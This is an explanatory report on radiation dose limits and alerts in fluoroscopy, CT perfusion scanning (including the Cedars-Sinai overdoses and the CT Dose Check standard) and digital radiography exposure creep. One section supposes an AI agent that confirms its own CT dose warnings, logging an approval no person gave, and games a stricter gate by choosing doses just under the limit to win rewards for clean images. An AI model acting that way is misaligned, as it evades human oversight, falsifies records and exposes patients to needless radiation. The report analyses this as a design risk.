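If a patient's skin is exactly at the measuring point, 30 cm in front of the detector, and a controller holds the beam at the normal limit for two hours, the skin receives 88 mGy/min × 120 min = 10,560 mGy, or about 10.6 Gy. That is five times the threshold for temporary reddening and enough to make the skin dry out and peel.

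The thresholds and times of onset in the table come from FDA's *Avoidance of Serious X-Ray-Induced Skin Injuries to Patients During Fluoroscopically-Guided Procedures* (1994). Each beam time is the threshold divided by the rate, taking air kerma as the skin dose. The times would be shorter if the calculation included radiation that scatters back from the body.

| Skin effect | Typical threshold | Time at 20 mGy/min, a usual rate | Time at 88 mGy/min, the normal limit | Time at 176 mGy/min, the high-level limit | Onset |
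|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early reddening | 2 Gy | 1 h 40 min | 23 min | 11 min | Hours |
| Temporary hair loss | 3 Gy | 2 h 30 min | 34 min | 17 min | 3 weeks |
| Main reddening | 6 Gy | 5 h | 1 h 8 min | 34 min | 10 days |
| Blistering and weeping | 15 Gy | 12 h 30 min | 2 h 50 min | 1 h 25 min | 4 weeks |
| Death of the skin | 18 Gy | 15 h | 3 h 25 min | 1 h 42 min | More than 10 weeks |

The rate limit rules out a serious burn within a few minutes of live viewing. But it caps the total dose only if viewing time is also capped, and the law doesn't cap it. Serious injuries also take time to appear, so a doctor who has just delivered 18 Gy sees at most some redness, and may never see the patient again.

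### The injuries behind the 1994 warning

The FDA heard unverified reports of fluoroscopy burns in 1992 and 1993, and confirmed some of them early in 1994. That September, the agency warned hospitals in *Avoidance of Serious X-Ray-Induced Skin Injuries* that even typical dose rates could injure skin in under an hour. This is true at the upper end of the typical range, where 50 mGy per minute adds up to 2 Gy in 40 minutes.

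*Radiation-induced Skin Injuries from Fluoroscopy* (Shope, 1995) counts 26 injuries reported to the FDA between January 1992 and October 1995. Twelve followed catheter ablation, a treatment for irregular heartbeat, and four followed coronary angioplasty, which widens the heart's arteries. One angioplasty patient, a 40-year-old man, had several procedures on a single day in March 1990. His back turned red about a month later and looked like a healed burn by late summer, apart from a small ulcer. The skin kept breaking down over many months, until he needed a 12 by 10 cm graft.

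Shope thought this man's skin had probably received more than 20 Gy over an estimated beam time of more than two hours. Two hours at 88 mGy per minute gives only about half that dose. A longer beam time, skin closer to the tube, recorded images or the high-level mode could account for the rest. None of these would have broken the law, which at the time set no maximum for the high-level mode. A badly adjusted machine can't be ruled out either, because nobody recorded the dose. Most of the hospitals the FDA contacted declined to give details, citing liability or confidentiality.

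A better-documented case in Shope's paper shows how high a total dose can climb at permitted rates. A patient with liver and bile-duct disease had 266 minutes of fluoroscopy over four weeks. Using records from the hospital's dose-monitoring programme, staff estimated a skin exposure equivalent to about 19 Gy from live viewing and 3 Gy from recorded images. The live viewing averaged about 71 mGy per minute, roughly four fifths of the normal limit. The beam moved between procedures, so the 22 Gy total is an upper bound for any one patch of skin, though much of the exposure probably overlapped on the lower right back. The patient died two days after the last procedure, so nobody learned whether a burn would have developed.

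A fluoroscope could stay within the limit throughout such a treatment and still injure the patient, because the limit applied to the dose rate and the injury depends on the total dose. The FDA's 2002 proposal describes the maximum rates as limits on output that still allow an adequate image. They were not calculated from how much radiation skin can tolerate. Similarly, a software gate that checks each command to a laboratory instrument separately does not limit the commands' cumulative effect.

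The FDA's first change to the equipment rules was another limit on dose rate. Medtech Insight, a trade publication, reported in 1993 that the agency was worried about "excessively high" exposure in the high-level mode and proposed to cap it. The cap took effect in 1995. It roughly doubles the time to a burn on a machine that would otherwise have run at twice the new maximum, but it does not stop the total dose from rising.

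### How common the injuries are

Serious burns are rare, but estimates of their frequency depend heavily on who looks for them. *Radiation-Induced Noncancer Risks in Interventional Cardiology* cites a finding that skin injuries occurred in fewer than 0.03% of heart procedures. Wagner (2007) notes in *Radiation injury is a potentially serious complication to fluoroscopically-guided complex interventions* that doctors had difficulty diagnosing the injuries because they had little experience of them. Most of the serious injuries were on the back, where a patient may not notice the early signs.

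Jaschke, Bartal and colleagues (2020), in *Unintended and Accidental Exposures, Significant Dose Events and Trigger Levels*, describe two follow-up studies. One found no skin injury lasting over a year among patients whose cumulative air kerma had exceeded 7 Gy. In the other, dermatologists systematically examined patients whose dose had exceeded the level for follow-up, and found acute radiation damage to the skin in about 9% and chronic damage in about 20%. In some patients, the chronic damage appeared after more than two years with no earlier reaction. The second study suggests that routine follow-up misses many injuries, though its figures apply only to the small group of patients with high doses.

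Bundy, McCracken and colleagues (2020), in *Fluoroscopically-guided interventions with radiation doses exceeding 5000 mGy reference point air kerma*, counted the procedures that exceeded 5 Gy at one American academic centre. They found 260 among 89,549 procedures between 2013 and 2019, or about 0.3%. These included neurosurgery, vascular surgery and radiology cases.

### Displays, trigger levels and follow-up

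Before 2006, most fluoroscopes did not show the doctor how much radiation the patient had received. The FDA's final rule (Federal Register, 2005) required new machines to display the current air kerma rate and the cumulative air kerma where the doctor works. The machines also had to keep the last image on the screen after the beam stops, so the doctor can study it without further exposure.

The rule also changed the alarm. Older machines had to have a timer that sounded after at most five minutes and kept sounding until someone reset it. The FDA pointed out that this requirement dated from before doctors used fluoroscopy to guide long treatments. Newer machines give a signal after every five minutes of beam time, and it can stop by itself. One commenter objected that staff would probably ignore a one-second signal, but the FDA considered the signal and the dose display sufficient together.

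Professional societies added dose levels at which staff should act. Jaschke and colleagues give the European *trigger levels* as 3 Gy to the most exposed patch of skin or, since few machines report that figure, 5 Gy of cumulative air kerma. For procedures on the head they recommend 3 Gy of air kerma, because the beams overlap more. Hospitals can set an alert below the trigger level so that the doctor has time to, for example, tilt the machine's arm so the beam enters through a different patch of skin, narrow the beam, record fewer images or ask a more experienced colleague for help.

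A patient whose dose passes the trigger level gets a note in the medical record and is examined after two to four weeks and again after six months. That schedule would miss the chronic injuries that took more than two years to appear, unless the patient knew to report them.

Fluoroscopy time is a poor substitute for dose. European guidance uses 60 minutes as a trigger only where no dose figure is available. In Bundy and colleagues' study, procedures above 5 Gy by interventional radiologists averaged 51 minutes of fluoroscopy, so a 60-minute alarm would have missed many of them.

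### The case against an automatic cut-off

None of these measures turns off the beam. Under the FDA's 2002 proposal, the five-minute signal would not affect X-ray production, and the European guidance lets a doctor continue past a trigger level if the benefit to the patient outweighs the risk.

A cut-off suited the Therac-25 because the excess beam did the patient no good. In fluoroscopy, the radiation that burns the skin also shows the doctor where the catheter is. If the machine shut off the beam at 6 Gy with a stent half in place, the patient would already have received the 6 Gy and might lose the treatment. Shope notes that these procedures often treat life-threatening conditions and are sometimes the only treatment available. The doctor therefore has to weigh the harm of further radiation, such as a burn that needs a skin graft, against the harm of stopping, such as leaving a coronary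 artery blocked, which can be fatal.

A cut-off would also have to rely on the displayed air kerma, which tracks skin dose only loosely. The eCFR allows the display to differ from the true value by up to 35%, so when it reads 5 Gy, the true value could be anywhere from 3.7 to 7.7 Gy. On a C-arm, the figure usually refers to a fixed point near the arm's centre of rotation, regardless of where the skin is. It also combines all beam directions. If a doctor spreads 12 Gy evenly over three separate patches of skin, each receives about 4 Gy, but the display reads the same as if one patch had received it all.

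The best argument for a cut-off is that doctors may not know they are close to causing a burn. Shope found that many of those involved in the early injuries had not realized how large the skin dose could be. A display and an alert address this without cutting off the image, if the doctor pays attention to them. Balter writes in *Managing High-Dose Fluoroscopically Guided Interventional Procedures* that some injuries are unavoidable but none should surprise the doctor or the patient.

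Regulators were also cautious because doctors could get around a limit. Some radiologists asked the FDA to allow 10 to 15 seconds of viewing at a higher rate than the high-level mode permits. They said doctors would otherwise keep using short bursts of high-rate recording to see what they needed. Attaching a video recorder could also exempt a machine from the normal limit, even if nobody watched the tape. In 2002 the FDA proposed closing this loophole for analogue recorders, but it dropped the proposal in 2005 because digital recorders could do the same job and experts did not agree on a suitable maximum. It left recording without any rate limit and relied on the dose display to inform the doctor.

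## Brain perfusion CT overdoses and the dose alerts that followed

Staff at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles gave more than 200 stroke patients about eight times the intended radiation over 18 months before anyone noticed, even though CT scanners displayed the dose. Most doctors who caused the early fluoroscopy burns had no dose display. After the overdoses, CT manufacturers added a warning that the operator must answer before the scan can start.

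### Scanning one slab of brain over and over

A stroke cuts off blood to part of the brain, and doctors need to know quickly how much tissue they can still save. In a brain perfusion CT, the patient receives an injection of iodine, and the scanner images the same slab of brain repeatedly for 45 to 60 seconds. Software measures how each spot brightens as the iodine arrives and fades as it leaves, and uses the results to map blood flow.

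The individual images can be grainy because the software uses only the change in brightness over time. *Custom CT protocol exposes Cedars-Sinai patients to excessive dose* (Brice, 2009) gives the standard settings as 80 kV and 200 mAs. The table usually stays still, though, so every pass irradiates the same tissue and the doses add up. One protocol sheet with these settings, *Brain Perfusion* (2025), lists a CTDIvol of 196 mGy, about four times that of a routine head CT.

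### The overdoses and how they came to light

In February 2008 Cedars-Sinai began using its own perfusion protocol in place of the one supplied with its GE scanner. A protocol is a stored set of scan settings, so the change affected every perfusion scan but no other kind of CT. The FDA's *Safety Investigation of CT Brain Perfusion Scans* (2009) counted 206 affected patients. They received 3 to 4 Gy to the head instead of at most 0.5 Gy, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA CT overdose probe focuses on Cedars-Sinai*.

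In August 2009 a stroke patient told Cedars-Sinai that he had begun losing his hair after a scan. The hospital suspended perfusion scans, went through its records and contacted the other patients. About 40% of the 206 patients who received overdoses had lost patches of hair, and many had reddened skin (Los Angeles Times, *Hospital error leads to 206 radiation overdoses*). In November the hospital found 54 more patients. It also determined that the beam had passed directly through the eye lenses of about a fifth of those affected, raising their risk of cataracts (California Healthline, *More Patients Exposed to High Radiation at Cedars-Sinai*).

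Other hospitals then found overdoses of their own. By October 2010, the FDA knew of about 385 overdosed patients at six hospitals. The New York Times' *After Stroke Scans, Patients Face Serious Health Risks* (2010) reported more than 400 patients at eight hospitals, with the highest doses, up to 13 times the usual amount, at Huntsville Hospital in Alabama.

The Cedars-Sinai overdoses were discovered largely by luck, because the doses were just high enough to cause temporary hair loss, which begins at about 3 Gy. If the new protocol had multiplied the dose by five instead of eight, patients would have received about 2.5 Gy, and few if any would have lost hair. They would still have had a higher risk of cancer, but nothing would have prompted anyone to investigate.

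### Why nobody noticed for 18 months

The dose appeared on the technologist's screen at every scan. In the Massachusetts Nurses Association's *Magnet hospital serves up radiation overdoses to 200 patients for 18 months* (2009), which reprints two Los Angeles Times reports, Stanford radiologist Geoffrey Rubin says that technologists in some places work more like button-pushers and that the user "becomes a little blind to these numbers". The new protocol also made the wrong dose normal, so a technologist who compared one perfusion patient with the previous one would have seen nothing odd.

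Radiologists could have seen the dose figure only if the hospital had chosen to save it with the images. The images did not look wrong, since extra radiation makes them clearer. Many patients told their own doctors about the hair loss, but scans so rarely cause it that apparently none of the doctors made the connection.

Two other hospitals also monitored doses poorly. County investigators found that Los Angeles County-USC Medical Center had not trained its technologists to watch the displayed dose (Los Angeles Times' *Two more hospitals report CT scan radiation overdoses*). Huntsville Hospital did not routinely record doses before 2009.

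### Which setting raised the dose

Cedars-Sinai said it had changed the protocol to get better data for diagnosing strokes. Health Imaging's *Cedars-Sinai explains CT perfusion radiation overexposure* quotes the hospital's statement, which blamed the overdoses on "a misunderstanding about an embedded default setting applied by the machine". The hospital did not name the setting. Radiologists elsewhere guessed that the hospital had raised the tube voltage to 120 or 140 kV, but voltage alone cannot account for the overdose, because going from 80 to 140 kV multiplies the output by only three or four.

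The most specific explanation comes from the New York Times investigation, which the surgeon David Gorski quotes in Respectful Insolence's *Unforgivable medical errors, revisited* (2010). The GE scanners had automatic exposure control, which GE described as a way to reduce dose. When used with certain image-clarity settings, it raised the dose instead, in some cases to eight times the proper level.

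On GE scanners, image clarity is set by a noise target called the *noise index*. In training slides, the AAPM warns against using the same index for every slice thickness. Thinner slices collect fewer X-rays and are noisier, so keeping the same index while halving the thickness roughly doubles the dose. Since dose varies with the inverse square of noise, a noise target about 2.8 times stricter than the scan needs would produce an eightfold overdose. A smaller error in the target, combined with a higher voltage, would have the same effect.

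The FDA's *Letter to the Medical Imaging Technology Alliance Regarding CT Recommendations* (2010) supports this account but does not confirm it. The agency told manufacturers that exposure control could raise the dose above that of manual mode if nobody checked its settings, and that in perfusion scans it might add complexity without reducing the dose. The agency also described a second way an overdose could happen. A full stroke examination can include a plain head scan to look for bleeding, the perfusion scan, and a final scan to look for lesions. The first and last use a high dose to get clean images. If somebody copies their settings into the perfusion scan, the scanner repeats that dose on every pass.

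The FDA said these problems appeared to contribute to the overdoses in general, but did not say which had occurred at which hospital. Exposure control set for a cleaner image than necessary probably raised the dose at Cedars-Sinai, but the evidence is newspaper reporting and a vague hospital statement rather than a published list of settings.

### Scanners that worked as designed

GE said its equipment had no malfunctions or defects. It argued that hospitals should have known how to use exposure control, which it considered of limited value in perfusion scans. It also faulted technologists for not noticing the displayed dose. Cedars-Sinai replied that GE's trainers had never mentioned that the feature, sold as a way to lower dose, could raise it.

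The FDA largely accepted GE's account of the equipment. Its inspectors found no violations at GE or Toshiba, the other manufacturer involved, and no evidence that either company had helped hospitals change their protocols in ways that caused the overdoses. The FDA's *Safety Investigation of CT Brain Perfusion Scans* (2010) concluded that the scanners did not overexpose patients when hospitals followed the manufacturers' specifications. But the agency still asked for clearer instructions, better training and software checks, which suggests it thought the design made the mistake too easy.

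Two hospitals, Los Angeles County-USC and Bakersfield Memorial, said they had programmed their scanners exactly as Toshiba told them to, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Toshiba declined to comment on individual cases.

Hospital officials in Huntsville told GE that they had deliberately used high levels of radiation to get clearer images, which GE called "a medical decision" (AuntMinnie). Regulators did not investigate at first because the hospital said it had made no mistake. There was no legal limit on patient dose. An interlock of the kind AECL added to the Therac-25 would not have prevented these doses, because it stops a machine that departs from its specified behaviour, and these scanners were working as specified.

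Diagnostic Imaging's *Cedars-Sinai accidents stir interest in scanner security* reports that GE and Siemens already offered passwords to restrict who could edit scan protocols, but that hospitals often left the feature off. A password prevents accidental edits, but it would not have stopped an authorised person who changed the protocol on purpose and misunderstood the result.

### How CT Dose Check works

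The National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA) published a standard called XR 25, or CT Dose Check, in October 2010. It defines two warnings, which the AAPM (2011) describes in its guidelines. Both are alerts in the ordinary sense, although NEMA calls the first a notification. They work as follows:

1. The operator picks a protocol and confirms the settings. The scanner calculates the CTDIvol and DLP that each planned scan will produce.
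2. It compares each scan with that scan's *notification value*. If the scan would exceed the value, a window opens and the operator must either change the settings or confirm them. Giving a reason is optional.
3. It adds the planned scan to the dose already delivered at each position along the body, and compares the highest total with the *alert value*, usually a single number for the whole scanner. If the total would be higher, the operator must enter a name and then change or confirm the settings. A hospital can also require a password.
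4. If the scan goes ahead, the scanner records the time, the threshold, the dose index and any comment, so that the hospital can review them later.

The second check detects repeated scans that the first one misses. Suppose a patient has a head scan of 60 mGy and a perfusion scan of 500 mGy, then moves, and the technologist plans the perfusion scan again. The AAPM's recommended notification values are 80 mGy for an adult head and 600 mGy for brain perfusion, so none of the three scans triggers a notification. The total at that position would be 60 + 500 + 500 = 1,060 mGy, which exceeds the usual alert value of 1,000 mGy.

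That default came from the FDA, which asked manufacturers for a warning at 1 Gy. NEMA's *Supplemental Requirements for User Information and System Function* (2013) then required them to ship scanners with an alert value no higher than that. Hospitals can change the value. AAPM's *CT Dose Notifications and Alerts* (2014), a set of training slides, explains how to raise it to a maximum of 2 Gy or switch the alert off, because some CT-guided procedures need many scans and an interruption could endanger the patient. In 2019 NEMA revised the standard to allow the alert to appear only once during such procedures.

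### How much room 1,000 mGy leaves

The AAPM explains the default as about half the roughly 2,000 mGy at which skin injury begins. The comparison is approximate because CTDIvol is not skin dose. In a head scan with a moving table, the two are about equal. When the table stays still, the skin receives about half the CTDIvol, so reddening in a perfusion scan begins at a CTDIvol of around 4,000 mGy, four times the level that triggers the alert.

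The FDA clarified in 2010 that the 0.5 Gy expected at Cedars-Sinai was a skin dose. By the AAPM's conversion, the original protocol's CTDIvol was about 1,000 mGy. If the 3 to 4 Gy was also a skin dose, the altered protocol's was 6,000 to 8,000 mGy. An alert would certainly have appeared for the first patient in February 2008. It might also have appeared under the original protocol. If so, staff would already have been used to dismissing it.

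Doses from other scans are much further below the threshold. A routine adult head CT has a CTDIvol of about 50 mGy, and an abdominal CT has about 10 to 15 mGy.

| Scan | Typical CTDIvol | AAPM notification value | Increase needed for a notification | Increase needed for the 1,000 mGy alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult head | About 50 mGy | 80 mGy | 1.6 times | 20 times |
| Adult abdomen | 10–15 mGy | 50 mGy | 3 to 5 times | 70 to 100 times |
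| Brain perfusion | About 200 mGy | 600 mGy | 3 times | 5 times |

Suppose a hospital's new abdominal protocol doubles the CTDIvol from 10 to 20 mGy over a 45 cm scan. Each patient receives roughly 7 mSv more, and neither warning appears. Over 10,000 patients, the extra dose adds up to 70,000 mSv, and the linear model predicts about seven extra cancers from it.

The AAPM chose high notification values because a third of American adults were obese when it wrote the guidelines, and large patients need more radiation. Lower values would have triggered constant warnings that operators learned to ignore. It aimed for notifications on about 5% of scans and accepted that some higher-than-optimal settings would pass. Dose Check also does not account for patient size. Aaron Sodickson, an emergency radiologist in Boston, pointed out that small patients may therefore be overexposed while large ones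 trigger warnings for appropriate scans (AuntMinnie). In its slides, the AAPM describes Dose Check as a way to prevent egregious errors and tells hospitals that it was never designed for dose optimisation.

### Adoption, overrides and alert fatigue

Hospitals were slow to learn about the standard. Miller, Bhargavan-Chatfield and colleagues (2014) surveyed facilities in the American College of Radiology's dose registry, and 170 replied. As of June 2013, 57% knew of the standard, 51% knew of the AAPM's values and 44% had a scanner that could use them, according to Health Imaging. Facilities outside the registry probably knew less, since those in it had already chosen to track their doses. A 2014 law then tied Medicare payments to such features, which gave hospitals a reason to buy capable scanners but not to choose sensible thresholds.

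The warnings are infrequent where hospitals maintain their protocols well. In *Use of CT dose notification and alert values in routine clinical practice*, Howard, McCollough and colleagues found that the warnings had a negligible effect on workflow at the Mayo Clinic. Notifications appeared in 1.2% of examinations, mostly because of large patients or the repeated low-dose scans that time the arrival of contrast. In *Notifications and alerts in patient dose values for computed tomography*, Vano, Loose and colleagues (2022) attribute the low rate partly to the clinic's reviewed protocols and new scanners, and consider a rate of 0.1 to 1% reasonable.

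A low notification rate can also mean that the check misses examinations above the threshold. Dalah, Al Musfari and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges Associated with Effective Implementation of CT Dose Check Standards*, compared the scanners' own notifications with an after-the-fact review of 13,037 examinations at three hospitals in Dubai. Both used thresholds of twice the local reference level. The scanners flagged 4.15% of examinations and the review flagged 7.98%, mostly because the scanners checked each scan series separately. For an abdominal examination with contrast, the DLP threshold was 1,194 mGy·cm and one series usually came to between 400 and 500, so four series could total 1,800 without a notification.

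Figures on how often CT operators override dose warnings are scarce, but drug prescribing suggests how people respond to repeated alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates of 49 to 96% for drug interaction warnings, with a median of 87%. One hospital's system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. CT notifications are much rarer, so operators may take them more seriously. An override can also be correct, as it often is for a large patient.

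Poorly chosen thresholds can cause the same alert fatigue in CT. The *Brain Perfusion* protocol sheet lists an expected dose of 196 mGy but a notification value of 80 mGy, the AAPM's figure for an ordinary head scan. On a scanner configured that way, every correct perfusion scan would trigger a notification. A scan at eight times the expected dose, about 1,570 mGy, would trigger the same notification, and the technologist could distinguish it only by the separate alert, which prompts for a name.

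Warnings after the scan have similar problems. In *Radiation dose tracking in computed tomography*, documentation errors accounted for 57% of false alerts and patient size for the rest. The researchers gave radiographers a tool for commenting on alerts, which the radiographers used for 17% of studies. True alerts fell from seven to three, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

### When software answers the warning

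In October 2009 Thomas Dehn, a radiologist at an American imaging-management company, suggested a dose threshold that a scanner could not exceed unless a person confirmed that the dose was intentional. Dose Check follows this idea, but it works only if that person considers whether the dose is right. The staff at Huntsville wanted the high dose and would presumably have confirmed it.

An AI agent that sets scan parameters could confirm its own settings, because the window requires a name and a click, and software can supply both. The hospital's log would then record an approval that no person had given. If the agent's developers reward it for clean images or completed scans, confirming is a step towards a higher score.

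Sending the warning to a technologist keeps a person involved, but the technologist has to judge settings that another person or a machine chose. At Cedars-Sinai, colleagues had written the protocol and exposure control had probably chosen the current, and the technologists saw the resulting dose and carried on. An agent that picks new settings for each patient would make the judgement harder, because the technologist would have no standard figure to compare them with.

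A hospital could instead use a software gate to make the threshold a hard limit for the agent alone. Only a person with a password the agent doesn't have could approve an exception. The AAPM insists that a medically critical scan must always be able to proceed, and it still could, because a technologist could take over.

Such a gate could also be much stricter than Dose Check. The AAPM kept its thresholds high to avoid alerting people too often, whereas an agent could handle most rejections by recalculating, without involving a technologist. For an abdominal scan of an average-sized adult, the gate might allow 20 mGy instead of 50. But an agent rewarded for cleaner images would then have reason to routinely choose 19 mGy, even when 10 would be enough, and the gate would pass every scan.

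## Digital radiography: doses that drifted upwards without breaking a limit

Radiation doses in ordinary X-ray imaging rose in many hospitals after digital detectors replaced film. Technologists raised their settings a little at a time because cleaner images drew fewer complaints, so doses rose even without a badly written protocol like the one at Cedars-Sinai. Radiologists call this drift *exposure creep*. AuntMinnie's *Strategies for reducing 'dose creep' in digital x-ray* credits Matthew Freedman of Georgetown University and David Gur of the University of Pittsburgh with reporting it independently in 1993.

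The drift broke no dose limit because patients have no dose limits, and the added risk per image is tiny. A chest X-ray has an effective dose of about 0.02 mSv. Raising that dose by half for ten million chest X-rays would add 100,000 mSv in total, or about ten extra cancers under the linear model.

### How film limited the dose

Too little radiation left X-ray film pale and too much turned it black, so a technologist could see either mistake and often had to take the picture again. ICRP's *Managing Patient Dose in Digital Radiology* (2004) contrasts this with digital systems, which produce good images over a wide range of doses.

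The first widespread digital method, computed radiography, kept the film cassette but put a reusable phosphor plate inside it, which a laser scanner reads after the exposure. Later systems have electronic detectors that send the image straight to a computer. In both, software sets the brightness after the exposure:

1. The detector records a signal at each pixel that depends on how many X-rays arrived.
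2. Software corrects for faulty pixels and uneven sensitivity.
3. It picks out the pixels that show the relevant anatomy and leaves out others, such as those in the bare beam beside the body.
4. It converts the values of the remaining pixels to a standard range of greys, whatever the overall signal was.

The last processing step keeps the image equally bright whether a technologist quadruples the mAs or cuts it to a quarter. Quadrupling the mAs halves the relative noise, so the image looks better. Cutting it to a quarter doubles the relative noise, and a radiologist may no longer see faint detail. Only an extreme overexposure saturates the detector and spoils the image.

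### One-sided feedback

In *An exposure indicator for digital radiography*, a report for the AAPM, Shepard, Wang and colleagues (2009) write that most radiologists complain about underexposed images but not about high doses, unless the detector has visibly saturated. Technologists quickly learn that a higher setting avoids the complaints.

Suppose a technologist raises the mAs by 25% after each complaint and never lowers it. After three complaints the dose has nearly doubled (1.25³ = 1.95). It stops rising once it satisfies the most demanding radiologist, who may want a cleaner image than the diagnosis needs.

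Guesswork also raises settings, even when nobody complains. At the bedside, technologists often choose the exposure by judging the patient's size. If their guesses can be as much as 30% too low, they have to aim for 1/0.7 = 1.43 times the necessary exposure to be sure of an acceptable image, so the average patient receives 43% more than necessary.

Gur, Fuhrman and colleagues (1995), in *Spontaneous migration to a higher dose in computed radiography (CR) imaging*, observed the drift in two blind experiments. They trained two technologists and two radiologists to take and check bedside chest X-rays on phosphor plates, using the exposure for ordinary "400-speed" film. They then gave the team new cassettes, described as "better and faster", and reviewed the settings after four weeks of use on patients. Faster film needs less radiation, so the description gave the team no reason to use more.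 The researchers repeated the test with two other teams.

In the second experiment, the hospital alternated between film and digital images, which the radiologists routinely viewed side by side. The researchers counted the radiologists who complained. The dose climbed for two months, until complaints had fallen significantly. Exposures in both experiments settled 40 to 60% above the usual level for film.

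Some of that increase was probably necessary. Seibert (1996), in *Computed Radiography X-Ray-Exposure Trends*, put the best exposure for computed radiography at about 1.5 to 2 times the exposure for 400-speed film, so Gur's teams ended up near the bottom of that range. The experiments are good evidence that complaints raise the dose, but weak evidence that the resulting dose is too high.

A policy trained on radiologists' ratings or complaints would receive the same one-sided signal, because its score would fall for a grainy image but not for an unnecessary dose. The doses it set would probably drift upwards too, unless its score also penalised dose. This is an inference from experiments on people, not from tests of a policy.

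### The exposure index and the deviation index

A technologist who cannot judge exposure from the picture needs a number instead. Manufacturers supplied one early on, but each used its own scale. Fujifilm's number fell as exposure rose. Kodak's, later Carestream's, rose by 300 points each time the exposure doubled.

An international standard published in 2008 defined a common *exposure index* (EI). It is 100 times the air kerma at the detector, in micrograys (µGy), for a standard X-ray beam. A detector that receives 2.5 µGy therefore has an index of 250. The *deviation index* (DI) compares the result with a target chosen for that examination:

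DI = 10 × log₁₀(EI / EI target)

If the target is 250 and the detector receives 5 µGy, the exposure index is 500. The ratio is 2, its logarithm is 0.301, and the deviation index is 3.0. An exposure at half the target gives −3.0, and one on target gives 0. Each extra point means about 25% more radiation at the detector.

*Exposure index in digital radiography and its dependence on acquisition parameters* (Tsalafoutas, AlKhazzam and Kharita, 2026) reports the colours that one GE system displays by default.

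| Deviation index | Exposure compared with target | Colour shown |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | Half | Green |
| 0 | Equal | Green |
| +2 | 1.6 times | Green |
| +3 | 2 times | Yellow |
| +4 | 2.5 times | Yellow |
| +5 | 3.2 times | Red |

An exposure 50% above target has a deviation index of 1.8 and shows as green, so the GE display would not have flagged most of the drift that Gur and colleagues measured. A narrower green band would produce false warnings. Tsalafoutas and colleagues found that the index also changes with tube voltage, anatomy and X-ray field size, and they consider variations of up to 50% either way highly probable. They recommend allowing the index to deviate by at least two points in either direction before a warning.

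Averaging many images can reveal a drift too small to see in a single image. If individual readings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the mean of 100 images has a standard error of 2.5/√100 = 0.25 points, so a shift of 1.8 points in that mean would be easy to detect.

### What hospitals found when they tracked exposures

Seibert followed bedside chest X-rays on a Fujifilm system for two years. Exposures varied widely at first, and complaints about noise led technologists to overexpose a significant number of images. An audit found the excess, and after the technologists received feedback and training, exposures clustered more tightly within the range the radiologists considered best.

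Helen Warren-Forward and colleagues examined 18 months of records from two Australian hospitals with Kodak systems. AuntMinnie's *Study suggests ways to cut CR radiation* reports that the exposure index for side views of the lower spine rose by 7.1% at one hospital. Because the index is logarithmic, that rise, about 135 points from a starting value of about 1,900, means roughly a third more radiation at the detector.

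The manufacturer recommended an index between 1,700 and 1,900, and a technologist could raise the exposure by 58% without leaving that range. The researchers thought the whole range was too high, because one hospital had successfully taken 38% of its chest X-rays below it.

*Exposure Creep in Computed Radiography. A Longitudinal Study*, by Gibson and Davidson, provides the longest of these records, covering 43 months at Flinders Medical Centre in Australia. Technologists set exposures by hand in both departments studied. During the first 29 months, the index rose significantly across 17,678 chest X-rays in intensive care (p = 0.023). It showed no significant trend across 69,327 examinations in the emergency department (p = 0.120).

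Steady exposures could still be high. According to AuntMinnie's *Study shows CR exposure creep can be slowed*, about 40% of the emergency images were above the hospital's accepted range throughout. The share in intensive care rose from about 25% to 38% in 16 months. The accepted range was also wide, since any index from 1,400 to 1,800 counted as optimal and the exposure at the top of that range is 2.5 times the exposure at the bottom.

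In January 2010 the hospital began writing the index for each intensive-care chest X-ray in the patient's record, so that the next technologist could use it to choose the exposure. The rise stopped, but exposures did not fall. Gibson and Davidson credit this change, which is plausible because intensive-care patients often have repeated X-rays. But the study had no comparison group without it. Intensive care had also nearly reached the emergency department's stable 40%, so the drift may have been levelling off anyway.

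### Bringing the dose back down

Patient doses rose abruptly when San Carlos University Hospital in Madrid introduced computed radiography. Vaño, Fernández and colleagues (2007), in *Transition from screen-film to digital radiography*, analysed 204,660 patient doses and found that the median dose at the skin rose by 40 to 103%. Staff corrected the increase within a year. A programme of training and computer monitoring, begun in 2001, then brought doses 20 to 50% below their initial digital levels.

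The hospital's monitoring software averaged the doses of the ten most recent patients for each type of examination and displayed a warning if the average exceeded a reference level. Vano and Fernandez Soto (2007) argue in *Patient dose management in digital radiography* that a yearly audit, which had been adequate for film, could leave digital overexposure undetected for long periods. They blame the early dose increases mainly on a lack of training, especially in rooms without automatic exposure control.

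Automatic exposure control adjusts each exposure to meet a target, but someone still has to choose the target. Cedars-Sinai, the site of the perfusion overdoses, chose a deliberately cautious target index of 1,600 on some converted X-ray units. After radiologists found images at 1,400 acceptable, the hospital adopted the lower target everywhere in November 2014. On Carestream's scale, that change corresponds to 37% less radiation at the detector. The radiologists' review was needed because a lack of complaints at 1,600 did not show that 1,400 would be acceptable.

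Scott, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of digital radiography practice using exposure index tracking*, followed four of the hospital's units and found distinct clusters of exposures. One matched the current target, another an earlier target, and a third the settings technologists had used for computed radiography. Some staff were still choosing exposures from memory of older equipment. Recalibration and advice to use the automatic control helped cut the median dose by 40% in the protocols the team reviewed.

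The results varied by unit. For abdominal X-rays, the average index fell from 1,678 to 1,457 on one converted unit, but only from 1,693 to 1,625 on another. Without tracking, the hospital might have assumed that recalibration had worked on both.

A deliberate review can also raise the dose. In *Optimization of dose and image quality for computed radiography and digital radiography*, staff changed the image processing for computed radiography and cut the chest dose to a quarter of its initial value while keeping the images acceptable. On a newer digital system, they decided to double the chest dose to reduce noise.

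### What the index leaves out

The exposure index describes the radiation that reaches the detector after passing through the patient. Images of a thick patient and a thin one can therefore have the same index, although the thick patient receives much more radiation at the skin.

The patient dose at a given index also depends on tube voltage, because a higher voltage produces a more penetrating beam, which loses less of its energy in the body. In Warren-Forward's tests, an index of 2,000 at 125 kV could correspond to the same patient dose as an index of 1,700 at 70 kV, even though the detector received twice as much radiation at 125 kV. A technologist who lowers the voltage and keeps the index on the screen constant therefore raises the patient's dose.

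Comparisons between machines are also unreliable. On a Philips system, Tsalafoutas and colleagues imaged the same part of a phantom under different examination names and obtained exposure indices that differed six- or sevenfold. The *ACPSEM position paper*, which offers guidance for Australasian hospitals, notes that several prominent manufacturers did not strictly follow the international definition of the index.

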